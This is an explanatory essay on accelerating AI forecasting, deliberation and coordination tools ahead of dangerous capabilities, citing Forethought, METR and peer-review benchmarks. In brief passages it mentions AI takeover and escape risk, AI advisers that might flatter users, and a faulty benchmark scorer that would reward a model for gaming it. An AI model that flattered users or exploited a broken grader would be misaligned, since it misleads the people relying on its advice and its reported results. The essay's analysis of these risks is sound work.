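# Speeding up AI tools for forecasting, deliberation and coordination before dangerous AI capabilities arrive

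## The proposal and its origins

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence want to speed up the development and adoption of AI tools that help people forecast events, check claims, deliberate, negotiate and keep agreements. Companies will probably build many of these tools eventually, but perhaps only after AI has gained dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or enable a catastrophe, such as designing weapons or escaping human control. These researchers argue that if funders, engineers and institutions can get the tools working and adopted even a few months earlier, governments and AI companies will have better forecasts and better ways of reaching agreement when they face their hardest decisions about AI.

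Most of these tools are either epistemic tools or coordination tools. Epistemic tools, such as forecasters and claim checkers, help people find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools help groups deliberate, negotiate, or make and keep agreements. The strategy's success is measured by the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a tool comes into use because of an intervention. If a charity releases a forecasting system one week before a large company ships an equally good one, the speed-up is about a week, however good the system is.

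### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The proposal applies differential technology development, the older idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg identifies a possible first instance in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi developed and spread defensive warfare techniques and helped cities under attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

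The term is much newer. Michael Nielsen (2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Bostrom argued that bans are weak because someone will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. People can still influence the pace and order of development, so he wanted vaccines and diagnostics to come before biological weapons. He also wanted to speed up superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because it could help with the other dangers. The present proposal keeps his reasoning but treats AI progress in general as the main hazard and particular uses of AI as the protection.

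Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their announcement of the preprint described it as, to their knowledge, the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. Their precedent is low-emission energy, which societies have deliberately advanced to limit climate change. They name three types of protective technology: safety technologies, which modify a risky technology, as carbon capture does for a power plant; substitutes, which replace it; and defensive technologies, which shield people from its effects. A forecasting system protects people less directly, by improving the decisions of those who have to deal with a dangerous AI model, so its benefit depends on what they then do.

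The approach requires that someone can anticipate what a technology will do and that someone can change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable", and the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) brought the idea to a much wider public. Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, was responding in part to effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want technology in general to advance faster. He proposed "d/acc" instead, where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He traces d/acc to differential technology development and adds the political condition that protection should not require giving more power to a central authority.

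Much of Buterin's essay concerns vaccines, clean air and cryptography, but the part on what he calls "info-defense" comes close to the present proposal. In it he praises prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve it. He also recommends Polis, software that looks for points of agreement between groups who otherwise disagree. He concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of stretching the term "defense", since a tool that helps well-meaning people reach consensus doesn't protect anyone from an attacker.

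### From a list of projects to a programme

The AI-specific version took shape in 2024. Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (January 2024) listed things worth doing if transformative AI arrives within about ten years. Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work or otherwise change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Finnveden wanted good AI advice on whether AI systems might turn against their makers, the moral status of digital minds, and how nations could coordinate during an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

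One of the better reasons to leave such questions for later is that more capable AI will help answer them. Finnveden replied that nobody knows whether AI will become good at this analysis before it gains the abilities that cause the problems. He thought it plausible that the problems would come first, because inventing a frightening technology gives clearer feedback than working out a policy for it, and current training methods rely on clear feedback. Philosophy and much of policy also lack ground truth, an independent way to check a tool's answers. He hoped people could find methods that work on checkable questions and apply them to the rest.

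His second reason for starting early was that reputations take years to build, and a trustworthy organisation that fills a niche first may hold a semi-permanent advantage over later rivals. The same advantage could also lead to trust lock-in, where people keep trusting an early tool whether or not it deserves it.

Seven months later Finnveden took up an awkward question that the list had left open: can anyone advance this kind of ability without advancing everything else? In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which he wrote for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he separates "understanding" from "building". Forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy belong to understanding. Coding, AI research, biological research and robotics belong to building. He sees four differences that might let people push one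 ahead of the other:

- Building usually gives better empirical feedback.
- Precise mathematical models are easier to make for building, and more useful there.
- Building divides more easily into specialised parts, while understanding has to take in a lot of messy information from many fields.
- Political bias distorts understanding more.

Finnveden acknowledges that all four have exceptions, and he only suspects that more understanding relative to building would be good. He makes a bolder estimate of the stakes, saying that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people came to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's guess, but it shows how much of the danger he attributes to mistakes by powerful people who do not want a catastrophe. The whole strategy relies on that diagnosis.

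Besides technical work, the essay also discusses the work of getting people to trust AI-produced findings neither too little nor too much. Finnveden says he gives this less space because of how the essay came about, not because he thinks it is less important.

### Three families of applications

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, turned these suggestions into a named programme, with a list of methods and a recommendation about how many people should join. It sorts the promising applications into three groups.

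Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include AI forecasting, fact checking and AI for philosophy in the epistemic family. A good enough forecasting system could warn a government of a new technology and its strategic consequences in time to prepare. If it had a strong public track record, it might also give rival parties shared expectations to bargain from.

Treaty verification is one possible use of AI coordination tools. Sometimes every party would sign an agreement if it could trust the others to comply, but none will admit foreign inspectors to its most sensitive sites. An AI inspector could, in principle, examine a site and report whether its owner was complying, without revealing anything else.

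Risk-targeted applications each address a specific danger. The leading example is automated research and development on AI safety, in which AI systems do the design, coding and experiments with little human labour, so that methods for controlling AI keep up with advances in AI. Another is software that screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop someone from assembling a pandemic virus.

The grouping is based on a sequence in which people have to see a problem, agree on what to do, and then do it. Risk-targeted tools belong to the last step and mostly have their own fields of research in AI safety, computer security and biosecurity, so the sections below focus on the epistemic and coordination tools. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (September 2025) has the same focus and mentions risk-targeted tools only in a footnote.

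80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, accepts most of the argument but is much more cautious about how many people should work on these applications. Forethought thinks roughly 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should make them a focus now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people, chosen for entrepreneurial skill and good judgement, because the field is immature, nobody is sure which work will help, and some projects could do harm. Its endorsement is weaker as outside confirmation than it might seem, since its profile draws extensively on the Forethought paper and thanks Vaintrob for her input. The core literature comes from a small circle of people who comment on one another's drafts.

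Between December 2025 and February 2026, Forethought followed its earlier arguments with a series of product ideas. The series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), lists 19 technologies in five clusters, from tools that trace where a claim came from to automated negotiation between parties with confidential information. The intended readers include people who might build these technologies. Some of the ideas have little to do with arms control, such as a tool that would run in the background and warn users when they are about to do something they may regret. Forethought calls the ideas early sketches and expects that the real technologies could look quite different.

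### Applications, safer kinds of system, and slowing down

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes speeding up applications from two other ways to change the order in which AI technologies arrive.

One alternative, which Forethought calls differential paradigm development, is to promote safer kinds of AI system as the foundation for applications. For example, developers can make an AI agent by training a single system end to end, or they can take a language model and add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model search, steps to follow, memory or other tools. Scaffolded agents tend to work through written steps that people can read, so a safety-minded funder might want them to become the dominant kind. A change in foundations could last longer than a lead in any one application, but it is harder to bring about because rich companies develop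 the dominant kinds of system. Forethought also thinks that advancing one of these kinds may affect the overall pace of AI more than work on a single application would. The distinction between foundations and applications is not always clear, because an application in one generation of AI can become a foundation for the next.

The other alternative is to slow dangerous work through regulation, restrictions on hardware or a pause. Forethought includes this among the approaches worth pursuing, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up useful tools. Almost anyone can support a useful new tool, whereas people who want to slow a technology have to oppose those building it. A single team can also build a tool without permission, while a slowdown fails if one determined developer carries on. Sandberg's survey of past bans gives this view some support. Restrictions on nuclear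 weapons have worked fairly well because the weapons need rare materials and large facilities. Bans on human reproductive cloning have too, because hardly anyone wants it. Authorities failed to stop recreational drugs, file sharing and strong encryption, and no ban in the survey worked completely. AI resembles both groups, since the largest models need conspicuous data centres but a great many people want the results.

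A group can speed up a beneficial tool on its own, but the strategy also depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Building a tool early does not delay them, and it may bring them slightly closer through capability spillover, in which work on a beneficial tool unintentionally advances dangerous capabilities. In *d/acc* (2025), published a year after his first essay, Buterin writes that the most compelling objection he had heard came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there is no time to build all the good things, and people must slow the bad ones too. He responded by proposing legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. 80,000 Hours likewise sees no conflict between speeding up tools and slowing dangerous work.

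### The claims the strategy depends on

The case for acceleration depends on five claims all being true, about order, timing, performance, use and harms. Early tools do little good if any of the first four is false, and successfully speeding up their development makes matters worse if the claim about harms is false.

1. Order matters. People who have a tool before the corresponding dangerous capability arrives must do noticeably better than people who get it afterwards.
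2. Interventions can move the timing. Forethought itself finds it hard to imagine bringing a key application forward by decades. For the most profitable applications it expects that the room may be only weeks or a few months, and for neglected ones many months or even years.
3. The tools work. They have to perform on the questions that matter most in a crisis, which tend to be new, political and short of ground truth.
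4. Decision makers will use them, and will trust them about as much as they deserve.
5. The harms are smaller than the gains. Advocates infer this mainly from the view that most disasters come from error and failed cooperation, with malice the exception. Forethought concedes that some coordination tools could help a small clique to take power and hold it.

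## Why the order of arrival could matter

Forethought gives two reasons why getting a tool a few months earlier could matter. First, a small speed-up can reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive, so that people already have a protective tool when the danger it guards against appears. Second, when AI progresses quickly, its abilities change a lot in a few months, so a tool that keeps up with the best models may be far better than one that lags slightly behind them.

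For the second reason, there are figures from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. It estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), that length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the newer rate, tasks lengthen by nearly four-fifths in three months, compared with about a third at the older rate. These are mostly software tasks, though, so the figures may overstate how fast AI is gaining the judgement that a forecaster or negotiator needs.

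### A simple model of the race

Let D be the number of months from the arrival of a danger to the date when people have the matching tool in effective use, so D is negative if the tool comes first. Suppose D follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the gap is. The chance that the tool comes first is then Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Speeding up the tool by s months replaces μ with μ − s.

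If the tool is expected to arrive an average of 6 months after the dangerous capability, with a standard deviation of 12 months, it has a 31 per cent chance of arriving first. Speeding it up by three months raises that chance to 40 per cent. All the inputs here and in the table are assumptions.

| Mean gap (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Chance the tool comes first | Chance after a 3-month speed-up |
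|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 31% | 40% |
| 36 | 12 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 36 | 36 | 16% | 18% |
| −24 | 12 | 98% | 99% |

Speeding up a tool helps most when the tool and the dangerous capability are likely to arrive at about the same time. If the tool is likely to be three years late, the same three months of progress hardly change its chance of arriving first, and a tool that is likely to be two years early doesn't need the help. But a speed-up can still matter when the expected gap is large if the dates are uncertain enough. In the third row, the mean gap is still three years, but the dates are so uncertain that a speed-up adds about two percentage points to the chance that the tool arrives first.

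Each month of speed-up matters more when AI progress is faster. Suppose faster progress halves both the mean gap and the standard deviation, to 3 and 6 months. A three-month speed-up then raises the tool's chance of arriving first from 31 to 50 per cent. But its builders have less time to achieve that speed-up, and some slow steps, such as persuading a ministry to use the tool, won't necessarily go faster when models improve.

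The gain in the tool's chance of arriving first must still be multiplied by the value of arriving first. If arriving first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points (another assumption), a 9-point gain lowers it by a little under 0.2 points. Capability spillover would reduce this benefit. If work on the tool also brings the danger one month closer, the net speed-up falls from three months to two. The model also gives a one-week lead the same value as a two-year lead, which is clearly too simple. But Forethought points out that a speed-up that soon fades can still be vital if it comes at a crucial time.

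### What an early tool might prevent

Finnveden guesses that well-calibrated beliefs, in which stated probabilities match how often things happen, would more than halve his probability of an AI takeover. This reflects his view, in a 2024 essay for Forethought, that most of the takeover risk comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who underestimate the danger. Similarly, he thinks nearly everyone with power opposes extinction, and he strongly suspects that they could prevent the exceptions from causing it.

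There is decent evidence that people misjudge the pace of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A tool that corrected this bias would have given governments more warning. It would not necessarily have changed their view of takeover risk, since someone can expect rapid progress and still think it will go well.

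Correct beliefs also help less when people see a danger but carry on because they expect a rival to do so anyway. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the AI developer Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, so the company is almost certainly aware of the pace. Finnveden's estimate allows for such cases, since up to half of his takeover probability would remain even if people's beliefs were good. Tools that help rivals reach agreements would have to address much of that remaining risk.

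Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, tries to connect better beliefs to joint action. He imagines AI advisers that meet three conditions:

- People trust them and turn to them for advice.
- They deserve that trust, because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true and avoid self-deception.
- They share enough of a foundation that different advisers, and the people they advise, can trust one another's reasoning.

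Goldhaber argues that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, these advisers would recommend against one, and humanity could coordinate around that advice. He insists that nobody should build this conclusion into them beforehand, because doing so would destroy the trust the plan relies on.

In one of his two scenarios, everyone has such an adviser. People learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion, and they know that others with equally good advisers are probably learning the same. This shared knowledge leads more and more people to openly support stopping the race. In the other, governments use the advisers. Each government has a reason to sabotage its rivals' AI systems before one of them gains a decisive advantage, and the advisers help all of them see this trap. They also recommend hardware and institutions that would let each side check on the others.

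The second scenario deals with the problem of rivals more directly, but it needs both working verification and good advice. Goldhaber himself worries that advisers might flatter their users or pick up their developers' bias against concerns about catastrophe, and that it may be too hard to check whether their advice is wise. He also worries that trustworthy advisers will take too much longer to build than merely cleverer ones. An AI able to give sound advice about an intelligence explosion may be nearly able to help start one, so the two abilities could plausibly arrive close together. Each month gained would then be valuable, but the adviser would have little time to earn a reputation.

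### Why a head start might last

Finnveden thinks the tools and habits society ends up with may be path-dependent, meaning that early events could shape them. If they aren't, a head start matters only while it lasts. His Forethought essay gives five reasons for path dependence, which he considers plausible but less solid than his case for the importance of good beliefs.

His first reason is that people already reason worse than their technology would allow, because political and self-serving incentives distort what they believe, and better AI won't automatically remove those incentives. His second is that bad reasoning tends to perpetuate itself. People often choose the truth when someone presents the choice clearly, but those who start with poor methods can't tell which new methods are better.

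His third reason bears most directly on timing. Before a powerful new method has produced unwelcome answers, most people expect it to support what they already believe, so they may be happy to invest in it. They may oppose it once they learn it will contradict them. A government could more easily adopt a forecasting system before an AI crisis than after the system has forecast that the government's own AI policy will fail.

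Finnveden can imagine leading AI companies continually investing in their models' forecasting and strategic analysis, but he can just as easily imagine them using the models almost entirely for technical research. He admits that he may be able to imagine both only because he knows too little. He also wants companies, governments and opposition parties to get access to strong analytical tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

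The points about opposition and access are the stronger arguments for haste, because each describes an opportunity that can be lost by waiting. Trust lock-in also makes early choices last, whether they are good or bad. The distorting incentives are a weak argument for haste, since they would affect an early tool as well as a late one.

### Three orders of events

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks which large change AI will bring first, and sketches three trajectories.

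In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, then arrives while the world and its institutions are still much like today's. Forethought would prepare for this path mainly by getting ready to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown.

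In a turbocharged economy, AI agents drive growth across many industries before the explosion begins. Research speeds up but still needs people. Society learns by trial and error to handle agents about as capable as humans, while some people become extremely rich and many lose their jobs. That experience might make institutions more competent, but it might also leave them in turmoil, with small elites making the important decisions.

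On the third path, which Forethought calls epistemics first, AI becomes part of the infrastructure through which people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Those who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can now and can avoid major unforced errors if they choose to. Plans that need very ambitious coordination become more realistic. The same infrastructure could mislead people on a huge scale, so having these tools arrive first isn't enough to make this path a good one.

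Forethought regards the silent path as unusually dangerous, and suggests that speeding up other uses of AI could help the world avoid it if that path is likely but not inevitable. This is the same condition as the race being close, but applied to the world's whole trajectory.

Forethought also argues from the division of labour that only people alive before the first transformation can shape it, while later transformations will get attention from more people and from enormous amounts of AI labour. Early changes are also easier to predict. Forethought is more confident that the order is worth studying than it is in its tentative view that changes in reasoning and coordination could come early.

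### Whether AI is moving too fast

Someone who expects the silent path can object that AI will advance too quickly for any earlier transformation, because there may be no time to develop new tools or for people to adopt them. Forethought replied in December 2025 that existing systems already seemed close to being able to bring about important changes. It also argued that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should be capable enough to change a lot, and that people can adopt a tool suddenly once it is good enough.

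Since then the evidence for very fast progress has become stronger. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

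METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts sharply. The group is behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their estimates for the superhuman researcher differ by more than a year depending on the method. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028, while the group's fuller model gives a median of February 2027 using only the runs that match METR's findings.

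A plan that relies on any one date is fragile if careful forecasters can revise their forecasts this much in three months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that they later inferred from METR's report in November.

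Cotra, who works at METR, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would be a large effect because it would require speeding up researchers' labour about tenfold, though she is very uncertain of that figure. Training compute and better algorithms both contribute to a model's capability, so if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, and computing power for experiments also stays on trend, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or about four to nine times. She arrives at about ten by allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. An Anthropic researcher would then do ten days' work in a day. If the acceleration compounds,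 her simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power, and METR did not rule this out. In one model he uses, doubling the growth of experimental compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. He also thinks employees' reports of working up to 12 times faster are implausible, because even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for the latest AI, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

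His other main point is that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Progress towards broader superintelligence might stall for lack of data from other fields. That would give the world more time, but it could also delay the tools, because data for forecasting political events and judging policies is scarce too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months at the present pace, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz wants plans that can work if the crucial events happen in 2027, with a fallback if they don't.

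In the simple model, the benefit of a speed-up depends on both when the danger arrives and how long the tool takes to develop. If the danger is 12 months away, with the same 12-month standard deviation as before, a three-month speed-up raises the chance that a tool needing 18 months to reach effective use arrives first from 31 to 40 per cent. For a tool needing three years, the chance rises only from about 2 to 4 per cent. If the danger is four years away, the quicker tool already has a 99 per cent chance of arriving first without the speed-up, so the slower one benefits more, with its chance rising from 84 to 89 per cent.

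Forethought's reply is therefore stronger for some tools than for others. Progress at double the pace is still gradual, so useful intermediate systems should still appear, but people will have less time to adopt each one before the next arrives. A forecasting system for a few officials and company leaders might be ready in time even if the shorter forecasts are right. Goldhaber's public cascade, which requires nearly everyone to have trustworthy advisers, would probably be ready only if the longer ones are.

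## Ways to speed up a particular AI application

Vaintrob describes a pipeline from a model's underlying ability to a system that performs a particular task well, then to a product, and finally to people using it. She thinks the ability often exists months before anything usable does, partly because there are more opportunities for AI products than people pursuing them. She sets aside new learning algorithms as too general for speeding up a particular application. The remaining places to look for removable delays are the application's data and tests, its scaffolding and extra training, the computing power it gets, and whatever stands between a working system and its users.

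### What an outsider can do

An outsider can collect examples of a task done well or badly and write a test that scores new attempts. Developers can train a model against the test automatically, and if the test is respected, companies may work to score well on it without the outsider paying them. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting scarce data directly. Some useful data already exists but is hard to access. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points to scientific datasets on hard drives in government agencies and universities, and argues that releasing such data could bring beneficial abilities sooner.

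A faulty benchmark steers developers towards the wrong behaviour. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to cases such as tax returns. One scorer deleted decimal points before reading an answer, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and marked it wrong. Rescoring the same answers with this bug fixed raised the share accepted by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. Training a model against the original scorer would have rewarded it for leaving off the cents.

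Scaffolding and further training improve an existing model's performance. The best recent evidence comes from AI systems that review scientific papers, because researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many a system catches. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested software that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71.6 per cent of the errors with this software and 59.8 per cent without it. The cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 31.0 to 55.8 per cent.

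Even with that help, the cheaper model caught fewer errors than GPT-5.5 did alone, so a team that spends months on scaffolding could lose its lead as soon as a better model comes out. Scaffolding can also make a model perform worse. A rival system that divides each paper among several AI agents cut DeepSeek's detection rate to 20.7 per cent. Extra training is no safer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models that their developers had tuned for reviewing. Both caught fewer than 3 per cent of planted errors, even in machine learning, the field they were built for.

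As AI takes over research, whoever allocates computing power increasingly decides which applications advance. Some finished systems also perform better when they run with more computing power. Outsiders rarely control computing power for either purpose, so they have to persuade AI companies or governments. Vaintrob says she doesn't know how AI companies allocate it.

Paying for more computing power doesn't always improve an AI tool. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors, but pooling the findings of different general-purpose models brought the total to 91.

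Many tools work but don't get adopted. Outsiders can help by building an interface that suits a particular profession, or privacy technology that lets officials use a tool on confidential papers. They can also create demand, for instance through an advance market commitment, in which a funder promises to pay once a fact checker has enough users. But Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness warns that even if a tool would benefit the whole organisation, some person or group inside must want it enough to risk their reputation on it. Institutions also change slowly, so Vaintrob worries about starting on them too late.

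### Work that lasts

In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects that much of the work that improves AI judgement in the short run won't matter after a couple of years. One reason is AI research's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing power have tended to overtake methods that rely on people's knowledge of a subject. He would therefore rather build a system that generates its own training material, such as forecasting questions that AI writes and later resolves, than a fixed series of steps copied from good forecasters. Cheaper computing makes such a system more productive but does little to improve the fixed steps.

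The other reason is that richer companies will do some of the work better. They already have huge incentives to make agents that can handle long tasks and use ordinary software, so Finnveden would leave that to them. He would still stay in close touch with the people building these agents, to plan around their advances and perhaps use their unreleased prototypes.

Results from Zubeldia and colleagues give some support to both rules. They compared a one-sentence request for a review with 978 lines of detailed instructions. On astrophysics papers, the long version raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 12 to 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37 to 53 per cent, but GPT-5.5's barely changed from about 61 per cent. These models are contemporaries, so the comparison is only weak evidence about what happens between generations. Their own reviewing system, which had a specialist module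 for checking numbers, caught 80 per cent of the numerical errors in those papers, while a general coding agent that wrote its own checks caught 91 per cent. With only 15 papers, that gap could be due to chance.

The benefit of giving a model information it lacks seems to last longer. The same specialist system, which had to fetch and read the papers that each manuscript cited, caught 47 per cent of citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27 per cent. That advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models already seemed to know the literature. Retrieval should therefore stay useful longest for documents that no model has trained on, such as a ministry's unpublished analysis.

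Finnveden also favours experiments on which kinds of AI argument lead people towards the truth. Researchers may be able to test a model on old questions by keeping later events out of its training data, but human volunteers already know about recent events, so these experiments have to run as events unfold.

Funding a short-lived tool is sometimes worthwhile because it can produce data that helps later tools. In other cases it is better to wait. IFP gives the example of mathematically proving that critical infrastructure software is secure, which looked extremely expensive in 2025 but could suddenly become affordable as coding models improve. It recommends preparing ways to notice when that happens and speeding up government purchasing in the meantime.

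The approaches so far aim to improve the tools themselves, which Finnveden calls a direct strategy. An indirect strategy uses demonstrations, benchmarks or arguments to show that powerful tools are coming, so that other people invest and prepare. He most wants to reach AI companies and governments, because they will have the best models and make the most important decisions.

Indirect work is easier to do well, because a demonstration can succeed even if its methods fail on later models or a richer company drives its makers out of business. But Finnveden is only somewhat in favour of indirect work, because he isn't sure that demonstrations in one field change minds. People may judge mainly by how clever the latest model seems. Benchmarks are a good compromise, since they can guide technical work for years and show outsiders how far the tools have come.

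### An example: finding errors in policy decisions

Forethought suggests that anyone who wants AI to help people avoid big mistakes might start by collecting datasets of identified errors. Suppose a small team tries this with British regulation. When a department proposes a new rule, it writes an impact assessment setting out the reasons, options, costs and benefits. The independent Regulatory Policy Committee then judges whether the analysis is good enough.

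The Regulatory Policy Committee has already found many of the errors. Its *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024) counts more than 4,600 formal and informal opinions. The overall verdicts won't be enough, because only 6 of 122 assessments finished with a red rating, according to its *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026). The text of the opinions is more useful. In July 2026, for example, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) passed an assessment of new rules for planning committees, but advised the department to distinguish the problems requiring intervention from its wider objectives. The Swedish equivalent, Regelrådet, could supply more outright failures. Its *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) found only 41 per cent of assessments acceptable.

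The team could also plant errors of its own. Models caught Litvak's first set of errors too easily, so later versions also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In an impact assessment, a similar error might leave out an alternative to regulation or the costs to a group of businesses.

The scoring scheme needs both recall, the share of known errors that the tool finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, because a tool could get perfect recall by objecting to every sentence. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) ran into this trade-off when it tried to draft opinions with AI. Its prompt objected to everything when set too critically and missed real gaps when set too leniently.

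Precision is harder to measure because experts miss errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers at a medical journal found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript. Something the tool flags but the committee never mentioned may therefore be a false alarm or a real error that the committee overlooked. Experts would have to check a sample by hand, as they did for *To Err Is Human* (2025), where they confirmed 83.2 per cent of 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers. If the team adds decisions that later turned out badly, it should also limit the model to what officials could have known at the time. *GPS-Bench* (2026) uses public records to reconstruct the information available before each policy decision.

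The prototype should try to judge whether the assumptions behind an assessment's costs and benefits are defensible, which is the part the committee found hardest. In 2025 the committee's AI tools could check whether an assessment followed the Treasury's method but couldn't judge those assumptions, so a prototype that checks only the method would add little.

The computing power needed to test the prototype would cost little. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about $0.30 per paper. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC compares the quality of impact assessments submitted by government departments* (2025) draws on a public spreadsheet of 174 assessments. Even at ten times Litvak's cost per paper, running a single model on all of them would cost about $520. The team should therefore ask an AI company for things that are hard to buy, such as early access to new models or a training run on the archive.

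The committee is a plausible first user. It was already considering a service that would give departments AI feedback before they formally submit an assessment. It worried that departments might treat this as box-ticking, learn to game it, or take early feedback as a promise about the final verdict.

The committee also uses only AI tools that the Department for Business and Trade has authorised. Dennen's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* explains that the department has its own assistant, shaped by two years of research with staff who handle sensitive material. The assistant continued after the government's AI incubator closed the original product, Redbox. Adding the error finder to the department's assistant might be quicker than seeking approval for a new tool.

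A new generation of models would make some of this work obsolete:

| Part of the project | Likely to survive | Likely to need replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Original documents and expert criticisms | Planted errors that have become too easy |
| Scoring scheme | Definitions of a hit and a false alarm, experts' checks | AI judges and settings tuned to one model |
| Prototype | Secure access to unpublished documents | Long instructions that compensate for one model's weaknesses |
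| Computing power | An agreement covering future models | The cost estimate and choice of models |
| First user | Working relationships and knowledge of users' needs | Training in one product's quirks |

### Acting without consensus

A team can build a dataset of public documents, a scoring scheme or a prototype without outside approval. Slowing a technology down takes much wider agreement because, as Forethought notes, discouraging one investor may lead another to step in. Vaintrob compares the choice between speeding up and slowing down with climate policy. She thinks taxing pollution and supporting clean energy both have a role there, but that supporting clean energy has had a lot of success.

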